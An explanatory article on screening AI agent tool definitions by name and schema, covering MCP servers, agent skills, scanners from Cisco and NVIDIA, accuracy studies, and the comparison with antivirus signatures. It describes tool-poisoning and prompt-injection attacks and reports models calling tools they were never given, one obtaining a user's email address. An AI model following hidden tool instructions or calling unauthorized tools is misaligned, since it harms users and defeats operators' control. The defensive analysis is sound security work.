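# Can name-based screening of agent tool definitions stop capability misuse?

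## What a tool definition contains and who screens it

An AI agent is a language model connected to other software, so that it can look things up and change things as well as write text. Each function the model can call is a tool. One tool might search a company's files, and another might send an email. For each tool, the model receives a tool definition, which is a short piece of structured text containing the tool's name, a description of what it does and an input schema, which lists the inputs it takes. The code that does the work is the tool's implementation. It runs outside the model and is not normally part of the model's input.

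Organisations that run agents want to keep dangerous tools from people who would misuse them. Name-based screening allows or blocks tools by their names, and often by patterns in their schemas too. Screening a tool's definition is appealing because the definition is short, reaches the model before the tool runs, and can be searched for suspicious words with a few lines of code. How much this can do against capability misuse, meaning the use of an agent's tools to cause harm, depends first on what the definition contains, who wrote it and who can read it.

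### How an agent calls a tool

An office agent might have five tools. `search_files` finds documents on the company's drive, `summarise_text` shortens a passage, `send_message` sends text to a recipient, `run_query` queries the company's database, and `delete_records` removes entries from it. Suppose an employee asks the agent which customers have contracts ending in March. The model cannot open the database directly, so it has to use a tool.

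OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, describes the process in five steps. The application (the program the employee types into) sends the model the question and the tool definitions. The model replies with a tool call, a structured message that in this case would name `run_query` and give the text of a query as its argument. The application runs the matching code with that argument. It then sends the output back to the model along with the earlier messages. The model either answers the employee or makes another tool call, which the application handles in the same way.

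A model's tool call is only a request. Software outside the model controls whether the call runs, and a developer can program that software to reject the call or require a person's approval first.

Tool definitions reach the model as text. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that the company's developer interface uses the definitions a developer supplies to build a special system prompt, the instructions that a model reads before the conversation. OpenAI's models receive definitions in much the same way. Developers with many tools can hold some definitions back and let the model search for them when needed, so the model may receive more definitions during a task.

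The company providing the model therefore receives every definition the model reads, even if the tool's code runs on a customer's own machine. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* separates client tools, which run in the developer's application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's infrastructure. With a client tool, the developer keeps the code, and Anthropic receives the definition, the arguments the model filled in and the result the application sends back.

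### The parts of a definition

In the format that Anthropic accepts, a definition of `delete_records` could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_records",
  "description": "Deletes customer records from the database. Use only when the user asks for a deletion. Deleted records cannot be restored.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "record_ids": {
        "type": "array",
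        "items": { "type": "string" },
        "description": "The IDs of the records to delete"
      }
    },
    "required": ["record_ids"]
  }
}
```

A tool's name is an identifier that the model repeats in the tool call and the application uses to find the code to run. Anthropic accepts names of up to 128 characters, made up of letters, digits, underscores and hyphens. These rules don't require the name to match what the tool does.

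The description states what the tool is for and when the model should use it. Anthropic considers a detailed description by far the most important factor in how well a tool works, and recommends at least three or four sentences. OpenAI suggests that developers ask whether an intern could use the function correctly with only the text the model gets.

The input schema uses JSON Schema, a standard notation for describing the structure of data. The schema lists each parameter with its type, marks the ones a call must include, and can restrict a parameter to a fixed set of values. Anthropic's sample weather tool accepts only "celsius" or "fahrenheit" as the temperature unit. In the definition above, the schema specifies a list of record IDs.

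A definition can also carry annotations, which are optional labels for how a tool behaves. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for sharing tools, has four that describe behaviour: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether a repeated call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside a closed domain. Client software can use them to decide when to ask for confirmation. But all of these annotations are only hints, because the tool's author writes them and an untrusted author can lie (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If an author leaves them out, the standard defaults to the riskiest case, a tool that may write, make destructive changes and reach outside a closed domain.

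The same author usually writes a tool's name, description, schema and code. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat a tool as a pair, T = (D, C), where D is everything the model can see (name, schema and description) and C is the implementation. Within D, the name and schema form a "syntactic interface", which specifies how to make a call, while the description is a "semantic contract" about what the call will do. The model chooses a tool based only on D, although D may describe C inaccurately.

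### MCP servers and agent skills

Many agents load tools that strangers wrote. The main channel is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which programs called servers offer tools to AI applications. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, and the US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), calls it the de facto standard for connecting AI-driven services. The application a person uses, called the host, runs a client for each server. Under the specification in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client requests the server's list of tools, the model selects one from the returned definitions, and the client sends the server a call with the tool's name and arguments. The server may run on the user's machine or a remote one. Its list of tools can change, and the NSA warns that an approved server can often change its capabilities without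 a new approval. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 16,000 servers were publicly available by August 2025, the vast majority from community developers.

Agent skills are a looser format. A skill is a folder that an agent loads to gain an ability, such as filling in PDF forms. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file, with a name, a description and instructions, but the folder may also hold scripts. At startup the agent loads just the name and description, about 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It reads the full instructions once it decides to use the skill, and it can run a bundled script without reading it, according to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*. The name and description serve as the tool definition, but the format has no input schema, so a filter that checks only what loads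 at startup has less information than it would with a tool. Anthropic advises people to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit the files of any others thoroughly.

### Three kinds of misuse

Harm can enter at different points, and the person who picks the tool's name is not always the person who means harm.

Sometimes a user wants an agent to commit fraud or break into computers, and writes or collects suitable tools and connects them to a model. This user chooses the names of any tools they write and usually controls the client software. Zhao and colleagues summarise a catalogue of 31 attacks that puts malicious users in a separate family from attacks that arrive through the tools.

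In other cases, an honest user installs a tool from a dishonest author. Zhao and colleagues study an attacker who publishes a server on a public platform under an appealing name and waits for people to install it. The model and the host application are also benign. The attacker fully controls the code and documentation, chooses the tools' names and writes their descriptions.

Harm can also occur when both the user and the tool's author are honest. An agent with legitimate tools may follow instructions that an outsider has hidden in an email or a web page, or it may make a mistake. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, describes agents that outsiders can induce to reveal credentials, misuse their tools or exceed the authority of the person they work for. In such cases, a well-meaning developer chose the tool names, and they may be accurate.

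Four parties could screen for these problems: the model provider, the registry that lists a tool for download, the client software (or a gateway, a program that relays messages between clients and servers), and the organisation that uses the agent. The information available to each varies from case to case.

| Kind of misuse | Model provider | Registry | Client software or gateway | Employing organisation |
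|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user with a harmful purpose | Receives the definitions and the calls | Has no view of tools the user wrote privately | Can screen only if the user does not control it | Can screen if the user works there |
| A tool author who hides harm | Receives the definition, but not the code of a client tool | Can inspect the listing, and the code if the author supplies it | Can refuse the server or one of its tools | Can audit the code and keep an approved list |
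| A hijacked or mistaken agent | Receives the calls and their results | Has only an honest tool to inspect | Can ask a person to confirm a call | Can log calls and restrict what tools reach |

### Who screens at present

Registries vary considerably in how thoroughly they screen what they list. The official MCP Registry makes publishers prove that they own the namespace, or prefix, under which they list a server, and leaves security scanning of the code to others. It removes malware, but under its MCP Registry moderation policy consumers should assume "minimal-to-no moderation". Docker goes further in its own catalogue, tying each local server to one exact version of the code and having AI agents review incoming changes. ClawHub, a registry of skills, scans them. Its report on one skill, ClawHub's *mcp-registry* (2026), is based on the instructions, the metadata and signals from a static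 scan, and the scanner does not execute the skill. Anthropic reviews the connectors in its directory against listing criteria but does not security-audit any MCP server, according to Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization*.

Much of the screening by name happens in client software, under rules set by an employer. These rules usually take the form of an allowlist, which permits only what is on it, or a blocklist, which does the reverse. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users connect any server by default, but administrators can restrict this with either kind of list or with a fixed set of servers. In Cline, another coding agent, an organisation can set an allowlist so that a local server connects only if its configured name matches an entry. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) describes matching servers for its Copilot assistant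 by web address, by the command that starts them, or by name. GitHub offers name matching as a convenience and does not regard it as a security control.

These lists apply to servers. The server names in them come from the user's own configuration, whereas the server's author names the tools inside it. Some clients also control individual tools. In Claude Desktop, Anthropic lets administrators of managed servers set each tool to "allow", "ask" or "blocked". The MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call.

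An employer can also check much more than a tool's name. The NSA recommends that organisations keep an inventory of every MCP agent and tool they deploy, give server code their strictest audit, and scan their networks for unauthorised servers. It also advises them to run tools in sandboxes (closed environments with limited access), filter outgoing connections, and log each call with its exact parameters. It is more cautious about security proxies built for MCP, which it considers immature.

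### Syntactic, semantic and behavioural checks

All this screening draws on three kinds of evidence. A syntactic check looks at the form of a definition (its words, characters and schema structure). A semantic check looks at what the definition or the code means, without running the tool. A behavioural check looks at what the tool does when it runs, in a test environment or in live use.

A syntactic check of `delete_records` would find the string "delete" in the name. A person or a second language model could do a semantic check by reading the description, concluding that the tool permanently destroys data, and perhaps reading the code to see whether it does anything else. A behavioural check would involve calling the tool on a copy of the database and identifying which records were deleted.

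Yang and colleagues divide the work in a similar way in their own scanner. They use fixed rules to find known software with known flaws, since matching is fast, reproducible and nearly free of false alarms for the flaws the rules cover. They use language models for MCP servers and skills, which require an understanding of code and text that fixed rules can't express. They test deployed agents by interacting with them because, they argue, some weaknesses are visible only at run time.

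The owners of the office agent could start with one of the simplest syntactic checks. Their client software compares each tool's name with a blocklist of three strings, "delete", "exec" and "shell", and withholds from the model any definition whose name contains one of them. "Exec" is short for "execute", and a shell is a program that runs typed commands, so both words suggest a tool that can run almost anything. This filter removes `delete_records` and leaves `search_files`, `summarise_text`, `send_message` and `run_query`.

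## How name and schema filters work and what they catch

The office agent's filter searches each tool's name for three short strings. Commercial and open-source scanners use longer lists of patterns and search more of the definition, but their syntactic checks work the same way, by comparing text with stored patterns and reporting any match.

### From exact names to patterns

The strictest rule compares whole names. If the owners of the office agent put `delete_records` on an exact blocklist, the filter removes that tool but lets `delete_record` through. An exact allowlist of the other four names removes both tools, but it also removes every new tool, including harmless ones, until someone approves it by hand.

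A filter can also compare names with each other. Pydantic AI, a framework for building agents, does not register two tools with the same name. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, ran 45 attack scenarios against it and found that this rule blocked the 14 in which a malicious server reused a legitimate tool's name. They call the protection incidental because the framework does not inspect the tools' descriptions.

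Most filters use regular expressions, which are formulas that describe sets of strings. The office filter amounts to the expression `delete|exec|shell`, which matches any name containing one of those three strings. It would also block `list_executives` and `undelete_file`. If the owners required the filter to match whole words separated by underscores, both of those tools would pass, but so would `execute_code`, which the original expression catches.

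Regular expressions can also match phrases. *MCP Server Security Audit 2026* (Cankurt, 2026) reproduces a rule from a Cisco scanner that is meant to catch descriptions that pressure a model into using a tool. The rule looks for "you" or "user", then a term of obligation such as "must", then a verb such as "call", then "this tool" or "this function".

YARA, a rule language that malware analysts use, goes a step further by naming several patterns and joining them with a condition. A rule for the office agent might look like this:

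```
rule permanent_deletion {
  strings:
    $verb    = "delete" nocase
    $object  = "invoice" nocase
    $warning = "cannot be restored" nocase
  condition:
    $verb and ($object or $warning)
}
```

`nocase` makes the rule ignore capitalization. The description of `delete_records` contains "Deletes" and "cannot be restored", so the rule matches even though it does not mention invoices. In Cisco's *Advanced Features*, a guide to its scanner for code editors, the sample YARA rule flags any tool description or server configuration that mentions a company's internal test domain. A security team could write such a rule in minutes.

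Schema patterns apply the same idea to a tool's inputs. A parameter named `command` suggests that the tool runs whatever text it receives, and one named `path` suggests that it can open files. The Socket listing for MCPShield, a small scanner, includes rules for tools that take commands, file paths, database queries or web addresses, and for text inputs with no maximum length.

A well-designed filter normalises the text before matching. It splits names such as `deleteRecords` into words, converts capitals to lower case, replaces look-alike characters with standard ones and removes invisible characters. Some invisible characters have legitimate uses, such as in Persian spelling and emoji, so a scanner that treats every one as an attack will raise false alarms. Cisco's scanner for agent skills counts them and raises an alert when the count exceeds a threshold, which the user can lower.

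Suppose `search_files` has a parameter named `query` and `run_query` has one named `sql`. Three simple rules would treat the office agent's tools as follows.

| Tool | Name contains "delete", "exec" or "shell" | The YARA rule above, on the description | Schema has `command`, `path`, `query` or `sql` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_files` | Passes | Passes | Flagged |
| `summarise_text` | Passes | Passes | Passes |
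| `send_message` | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| `run_query` | Passes | Passes | Flagged |
| `delete_records` | Flagged | Flagged | Passes |

The schema rule flags `run_query`, which the name rule missed. Depending on the database account it uses, `run_query` may also be able to delete records. The schema rule also flags an ordinary document search. None of the three rules flags `send_message`, although it is the tool that could most obviously send data outside the company.

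### Cisco's and NVIDIA's scanners

According to its documentation, Cisco's open-source *MCP Scanner* connects to an MCP server, fetches its tool definitions and runs the user's choice of analysers over them. Two of the analysers that check definitions for security problems are purely syntactic. One applies YARA rules, and the other uses regular expressions to check whether descriptions and system prompts lack protective wording against 12 kinds of attack. The scanner can also compute a hash (a short fingerprint) of any binary file that comes with a server and look it up in VirusTotal, a malware database, but this does not check the tool definitions.

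The remaining security engines depend on more than patterns. One uses a language model to judge the definition, and another sends it to a Cisco service. The third is labelled "behavioral" but is a semantic check, because a model compares the source code with its documentation without running the code. When Cisco launched the scanner, it argued that existing security products lacked the context to interpret how language models choose and call tools.

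The YARA engine also works offline, so a user can save the name, description and input schema of each of a server's tools to a file and scan it without an account or a connection to the server. This is about as close as any published product comes to the screening that the office agent's owners have in mind.

Cisco's skill scanner has three presets. "Strict" checks for the most but produces more false alarms, and "balanced" is the default. "Permissive" switches off some rules, including a generic one for prompt injection (text that tries to give a model unauthorised instructions). Cisco recommends the permissive setting for trusted internal tools.

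NVIDIA's SkillSpector scans agent skills before installation. Its project page, *SkillSpector*, lists 64 patterns in 16 categories, and a later guide, *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation*, lists 68 in 17. The first stage searches every file in the skill with regular expressions and YARA rules, parses Python code to find risky calls, traces whether data such as passwords flows towards the network, and checks the skill's dependencies against a public database of known flaws. An optional second stage uses a language model to assess context and intent.

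The regular expressions and YARA rules are syntactic. The code analysis is partly semantic, because it follows data through a program instead of only matching words, but it can't determine why the data moves. Only the language model can detect a general mismatch between a skill's description and what its code does.

SkillSpector turns its findings into a score out of 100. A critical finding adds 50 points, a high one 25, a medium one 10 and a low one 5, and the total rises by 30% if the skill includes executable scripts. SkillSpector recommends "do not install" for any score above 50. Python's `exec()` function, which runs text as code, counts as critical wherever it appears, so a skill whose only finding is one `exec()` call in a script scores 65 and gets that recommendation.

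### Why organisations use them anyway

Pattern matching takes almost no compute and needs no language model. The frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli tested request a server's tool list at most once per session, so scanning the list at that point adds a negligible delay. An organisation can scan thousands of definitions every night on an ordinary computer without sending any of them to an outside company.

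The same pattern rules also give the same verdict each time they run on the same text. This makes it practical to put the scan in an automated build process, where verdicts that changed from run to run would hold up releases for no reason. Not everything in a "static" scan is repeatable, however. SkillSpector's dependency lookup, for example, can return a new result when the public database changes.

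A person can see why a rule matched, which is perhaps the most useful property of these filters. Cankurt traced one of Cisco's alarms to a project-management tool whose description said that it returns "project details including name". The rule treated the word "name" as a sign of personal data. A person can quickly understand that mistake and narrow the rule. A language model can also generate an explanation of its verdict, but that explanation may not describe what produced the verdict.

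### Measured accuracy

Measuring a filter's accuracy takes two numbers. Recall is the share of harmful items the filter catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Either is easy to improve if the other is allowed to get worse.

Shaikh and Montaruli measured both for a simple scanner of tool descriptions. They studied tool poisoning, in which a tool's author hides instructions to the model in the tool's metadata or output. They found no deliberate defence against it in any of the 12 set-ups they examined, so they wrote the scanner themselves. It used regular expressions to find wording that reads like an instruction, searched for encoded text, and applied a 500-character limit. They ran it on their 45 attack scenarios and 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers.

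| Check | Attack scenarios rejected, of 45 | Harmless descriptions flagged, of 125 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-like wording | 20 | 6 |
| Encoded text | 0 | 1 |
| More than 500 characters | 2 | 3 |
| Any of the three | 20 (44.4%) | 9 (7.2%) |

The regular expressions made all the correct detections, and the other two checks added only false alarms. Of the 25 scenarios the scanner missed, some placed the harmful text outside the description, the only part it scanned, and the rest used wording that the patterns did not cover. Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that mentioned another tool on the same server for a legitimate reason, such as directing the model to a better choice.

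The 7.2% false-alarm rate is per description, and servers usually offer several tools. If false alarms were independent, a server with 20 harmless tools would have a 78% chance of at least one. The 44.4% figure comes from scenarios that the researchers assembled to cover many kinds of attack, and the mix on real servers may differ a good deal.

An attack in a missed scenario can still fail, because the model may ignore the hidden instructions. Across all the frameworks and 18 models, the attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the runs that produced a verdict. The rate varied by model, from 0.4% with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% with Amazon's Nova Pro.

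*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 3,944 malicious agent skills and 4,000 harmless ones. The researchers took 703 of the malicious skills from public registries and 27 from the test suites of existing scanners. They generated the other 3,214 with a language model, which combined known malware and manipulative prompts with ordinary skills. A coding agent then ran each candidate in a sandbox. The researchers kept a candidate only if its intended behaviour appeared in the record of system activity or in the agent's output, or if a second model judged with high confidence that the attack was present. The kept skills cover 108 combinations of attack route, harmful behaviour and hiding place.

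The harmless skills were the most downloaded ones on ClawHub that had passed its security screening. They are a demanding test because popular skills, like malicious ones, often install software, run commands and request access tokens. All the scanners received whole skills, including instructions and scripts, so the results apply only indirectly to filters that check only a tool definition and therefore have less information.

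Guo and colleagues tried scanners built for skills as well as supply-chain scanners, which check the software packages that programmers download.

| Scanner | Type | Recall | Harmless skills flagged, of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP-DT | Supply chain, trained classifier | 99.5% | 3,858 |
| OSSGadget | Supply chain, static analysis | 97.3% | 3,587 |
| GuardDog | Supply chain, pattern rules | 15.4% | 49 |
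| SkillScan-Security | Skills, static rules | 84.0% | 2,542 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Skills, static rules | 35.6% | 384 |
| Skill Security Scan | Skills, static rules | 8.7% | 858 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Skills, rules and a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 |
| Sentry Skill Scanner | Skills, rules and a language model | 98.4% | 937 |

Microsoft's OSSGadget had excellent recall, but it also flagged 90% of the harmless skills, so an alarm from it is very weak evidence that a skill is malicious. A program can reach 100% recall by flagging everything, as Attention Tracker, a prompt-injection defence in the study, did. Skill Security Scan did worse than chance. It flagged 21% of the harmless skills and under 9% of the malicious ones, so in this collection a flagged skill was more likely to be harmless than an unflagged one.

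Cisco's static rules did better but still missed nearly two-thirds of the malicious skills. They caught 46.9% of those with harmful code and 18.7% of those that relied on written instructions. Harmful code often has to contain a recognisable call or address, whereas a harmful instruction can use the same words as a helpful one. Adding a language model raised Cisco's recall to 92.7% but almost quadrupled its false alarms.

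The choice of test set matters as much as the choice of scanner. VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus engines, caught 21.6% of all the malicious skills but 87.9% of the 703 from public registries. Most of those 703 delivered conventional malware, and two accounts had published 81% of them. A company that tested VirusTotal only on skills found in the wild would overestimate how well it detects malicious skills in general.

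Practitioners have also published anecdotal results from their own systems, and these are mixed. Churchill (2026), in *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, ran SkillSpector's static stage on the skills installed at a small firm. It marked 15 "do not install", nearly all of them official plugins from software vendors. In one plugin, it flagged a warning about prompt injection as an actual attempt because the warning quoted an example. Six weeks later, the same firm got better results from its own scanner. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools*, report that it caught all 20 poisoned tools planted as a test and raised no alarms on 42 real ones. Zero alarms in 42 is still compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 7%, and a scanner fitted to one firm's tools may do worse on others.

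Cankurt's audit is larger, but it too relies on one person's judgement. Cisco's pattern rules raised 27 alarms on 433 tools from 33 servers, and Cankurt considered six of them genuine concerns. Eight of the others came from the rule about obligation, which had matched ordinary advice to call one tool before another. Ten more flagged a browser tool's openly stated functions, such as taking screenshots. The audit gives a "false positive rate" of 78%, which is the share of alarms that were wrong (21 of 27). Those 21 false alarms amount to about 5% of the harmless tools.

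### Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

A hypothetical registry has 10,000 tools, of which 100 (1%) are harmful. Its filter flags 90% of the harmful tools and 20% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tools | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless tools | 1,980 | 7,920 | 9,900 |
| Total | 2,070 | 7,930 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,070 alarms are right, or about 4%. If p is the share of tools that are harmful, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

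share of alarms that are right = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

When p is small, harmless tools are so numerous that even a modest false-positive rate f produces more false alarms than correct ones. In this example, raising recall to 100% would increase the share of correct alarms only from 4.3% to 4.8%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 20% to 2% instead would increase it to 31%.

If the measured scanners performed in such a registry as they did on MalSkillBench, then by the same formula roughly 1% of OSSGadget's alarms would be right, and roughly 4% of those from Cisco's static rules. Around 69% of alarms would be right for VirusTotal, which flagged only four of the 4,000 harmless skills, but it would miss 78 of the 100 harmful items.

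Nobody knows the true share of harmful tools, and it depends heavily on the definition of "harmful". Guo and colleagues cite the security company Snyk, which found 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills on ClawHub, or 1.9%. NVIDIA cites a study in which 5.2% of skills showed signs of likely malicious intent. If 5.2% of tools were harmful, about one in five of the hypothetical filter's alarms would be correct.

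The filter still has some value. A flagged tool in the hypothetical registry is about four times as likely to be harmful as a tool picked at random, and about 0.13% of the tools that pass are harmful, compared with 1% of the whole registry. How the registry handles alarms matters more. If it blocks every flagged tool automatically, it loses a fifth of its harmless tools. If a person spends five minutes on each alarm, the review takes about 170 hours. An employer with 40 approved tools would face perhaps eight alarms and could check them all in an afternoon.

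### Withholding a definition and refusing a call

A filter can correctly flag a tool and still fail to prevent its use. The office agent's filter withholds the definition of `delete_records` from the model, but the tool's code stays in the application. If the model calls `delete_records` anyway, the application may look up the name and run the code.

Models sometimes call tools that are missing from their list. In *The unauthorized tool call problem*, Czapla (2026) describes a Claude model that made up a call to a function he had not yet given it, while working in a programming environment built by Answer.AI. The function already existed in the environment, so when Anthropic's interface passed the call on, it ran. Czapla then reproduced the behaviour with several Claude models and, in more artificial set-ups, with models from Google and xAI. In one test, a model given a single GitHub tool,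 for listing issues, called a different one and obtained the user's email address.

The models refused most such requests, but a change as small as an exclamation mark could determine whether they refused. So a developer who tries the forbidden call a few times and sees only refusals learns little about how the models will behave in use.

The problem arises only when the application looks up names in a larger collection than the list it sent to the model. This can easily happen by accident with an MCP client, which can reach every tool on a server even when the developer sends the model only some of the definitions. OpenAI's models usually run with structured decoding, which restricts output to the supplied formats and so prevents most of these calls. Czapla found that in early 2026 Anthropic's equivalent accepted at most 20 tools and could take a minute to prepare.

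The application can solve the problem more cheaply by checking the name again when the call arrives:

```python
if call.name not in approved_names:
    return "This tool is not available."
```

Answer.AI fixed its own libraries with a few lines of code of this kind. Names are reliable here because the application decides which code each name runs, so rejecting a name prevents that code from running. The check limits which tools can run but doesn't establish whether the approved ones are safe.

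Schemas also need enforcement. The owners of the office agent could limit the recipients in `send_message` to a fixed list of colleagues, but the limit works only if the application checks each call's arguments against the schema. Shaikh and Montaruli reported to LangChain, a widely used agent framework, that one of its functions skipped this validation for MCP tools. LangChain closed the report on the grounds that the function was working as intended.

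## How far the comparison with malware signatures holds

Like antivirus software, filters for tool definitions look for stored patterns, and some use YARA, a tool for malware analysis. Pattern matching worked well against early computer viruses, which gives some reason to hope it will work on tools too, but tool definitions meet only some of the conditions under which it worked.

### Why signatures worked

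A signature is a fixed pattern that identifies known malware. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) describes how researchers produced one. They took apart a new virus and looked for a sequence of machine instructions unique to it and present in every infected file. They then added those bytes to the antivirus program, which searched for them in every executable file on a customer's computer. Nachenberg calls the first such products "glorified string-searching programs".

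Signature matching suited early viruses because they spread by inserting identical copies of themselves into other programs. A laboratory that had analysed one infected file could therefore recognise any other file infected by the same virus.

Defenders also pooled what they knew. In 1995 Joe Wells started The WildList, a list of the viruses that were actually spreading. *Testing Malware Detectors* (Christodorescu and Jha, 2004) reports that the main certification laboratories required a scanner to find every virus on the current list and at least 90% of those known only from collections.

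Signature matching took little computation, though keeping it that way on 1980s computers required some ingenuity. Most viruses attached themselves to the beginning or end of a file, and almost all were smaller than 4 kilobytes. According to Nachenberg, scanners could therefore find the vast majority of them by reading less than 8 kilobytes of each program.

A match was also rarely wrong. A sequence of 16 bytes has 2^128 possible values, so a long signature is very unlikely to turn up in an unrelated program by chance. Real programs are less varied than random bytes, so antivirus companies estimated how often each candidate signature would occur in ordinary software and kept the rarest ones.

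The main weakness of malware signatures was delay. A laboratory needed a sample before it could write a signature, and customers then needed the update. According to a US patent for a virus detector, *Method and apparatus for detecting a presence of a computer virus*, it could take up to several months for a substantial fraction of customers to have a new signature.

### Viruses that changed their form

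Virus writers first responded by encrypting the main body of the virus differently in each infected file. The short routine that decrypted it stayed the same, so scanners searched for that instead. But these routines often had only 10 to 15 distinct bytes, and Nachenberg notes that shorter signatures made false alarms more likely.

The 1260 virus, which Mark Washburn wrote in 1990, was the first known polymorphic virus, meaning that its unscrambling routine also varied from copy to copy, using different instructions to do the same job. Some later viruses could produce so many versions that no list of signatures could cover them. Antivirus companies wrote special detection programs by hand, and Symantec's *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses* (1996) says that a single polymorphic virus often took days or months of work.

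Emulation solved much of this problem. The scanner runs a suspicious program inside a simulated computer, where it can do no damage, and lets the virus unscramble itself. It then searches the simulated memory for an ordinary signature. Nachenberg reports that this cut the time needed to add detection of a new polymorphic virus to minutes or hours. Five minutes of emulation per program would catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but no user would wait that long, and a scanner that stops after a few instructions may stop before the virus has unscrambled itself.

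Metamorphic viruses go further and rewrite their whole body, so emulation reveals no constant code for a signature to match. Simile, whose latest version appeared in March 2002, rewrote itself each time it ran. About 90% of its code was for this rewriting.

Antivirus makers also added heuristics, rules of thumb about what malware tends to look like or do. A heuristic can catch a virus that no laboratory has seen, but a heuristic match is less certain than a signature match. Behaviour monitoring applies similar rules to programs as they run on the user's machine. Symantec's SONAR, first offered with Norton AntiVirus 2007, weighed hundreds of attributes of a running program. Some, such as adding a shortcut to the desktop, counted in the program's favour.

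Signatures remained useful throughout, and emulation depends on them for its final step. But defenders stopped relying on a program's stored form alone.

### Cohen's proof

Fred Cohen, who carried out some of the first virus experiments in 1983, asked whether a perfect detector was possible at all. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defines a virus as a program that spreads by inserting a copy of itself, perhaps an altered one, into other programs. His proof that no program can identify every virus without error works by contradiction:

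1. Suppose there is a perfect detector, D. It accepts any program, always finishes, and correctly answers "virus" or "not a virus".
2. A programmer can then write a program, CV, that contains D and runs it on CV's own code.
3. If D answers "virus", CV stops without infecting anything. CV is therefore not a virus, and D was wrong.
4. If D answers "not a virus", CV infects another program. CV is therefore a virus, and D was wrong again.
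5. D gives a wrong answer about CV in both cases, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

Computer scientists call this kind of question undecidable. Cohen used the same technique to show that no program can always determine whether two programs are equivalent, so no scanner can detect every rewritten version of a known virus.

Evans derives the first result differently in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*. Evans starts with any program P, prevents it from making lasting changes to files, and adds an instruction to infect a file after P finishes. The resulting program behaves as a virus only if P eventually stops. A perfect virus detector could therefore determine whether any program eventually stops. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can solve it.

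Rice's theorem (1953) establishes the general result that when some programs have a certain behavior and others don't, no program can correctly tell them apart in every case. The behavior could be infecting files or deleting customer records, so the theorem applies to a tool's implementation as much as to a virus.

The undecidability results of Cohen and Rice concern what programs do, so they do not apply to the text of a tool definition. The office agent's filter can always determine correctly whether a tool's name contains "delete". But the name may be a poor guide to whether the tool ever deletes anything, and the filter would have this problem even without those results.

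### What the proof leaves possible

The proof shows that every detector that always gives an answer must be wrong about some program, but not that it must be wrong often or about programs anyone is likely to meet. Cohen points out that a suitable scheme can detect any particular virus, although a suitable virus can also evade any particular scheme. He suggests accepting both false alarms and misses in return for catching many viruses.

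The proof also assumes unlimited memory. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle an analyst could run a program until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state. Evans considers this hopeless in practice. A machine with 16 kilobytes of memory has 2^131,072 possible states, a number more than 39,000 digits long.

A more practical approach is to limit what programs can do. Cohen gives the example of a system that can only display files. Nothing on it can modify a file, so nothing can infect one, and no detector is needed. The owners of the office agent could similarly replace `run_query`, which accepts any query, with a tool that looks up a contract's end date and has read-only access to the database. They would then need to know much less about the tool's behaviour, because the database would reject any deletion the code attempted.

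Cohen and Evans appear to disagree about detecting malware by watching programs run, but their claims are compatible if they mean different kinds of detector. Cohen argues that precise detection by behaviour is also undecidable. His example is a compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself fits his definition of a virus, and whether it does so depends on its input. Evans sees no theoretical barrier to a perfect behavioural detector. Cohen's detector would have to determine in advance which inputs lead to infection, whereas Evans has in mind a monitor that can interrupt a program when it attempts a forbidden action. It is still difficult to define the forbidden actions without also stopping useful programs.

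Cohen expects a system to become steadily less usable if its rules block everything that might be dangerous, because those rules also block harmless sharing. An employer with a strict allowlist of tools accepts some of this loss of usability in exchange for having fewer unknown tools to judge.

### Tests of commercial scanners

The theory does not show how well real products handle changed programs. In *Static Analysis of Executables to Detect Malicious Patterns*, Christodorescu and Jha tested three commercial virus scanners on disguised code and called the results surprising. Their more systematic 2004 study used eight viruses written in Visual Basic, including Melissa and Anna Kournikova. Scanners from Norton, Sophos and McAfee recognised all eight in their original form. Christodorescu and Jha then generated between 31 and 5,592 variants of each virus, changing the code's appearance but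 not its behaviour, and ran them through all three scanners.

They also worked out how much of each virus the scanners' signatures covered. For four of the viruses, they published these figures alongside the share of variants each scanner missed.

| Virus | Norton AntiVirus | Sophos Antivirus | McAfee Virus Scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Kournikova | 3% covered, 12% missed | 41% covered, 12% missed | 100% covered, 75% missed |
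| Melissa | 100% covered, 87% missed | 100% covered, 100% missed | 23% covered, 5% missed |
| Lucky2 | 6% covered, 85% missed | 100% covered, 100% missed | 22% covered, 53% missed |
| Yovp | 7% covered, 56% missed | 100% covered, 100% missed | 20% covered, 38% missed |

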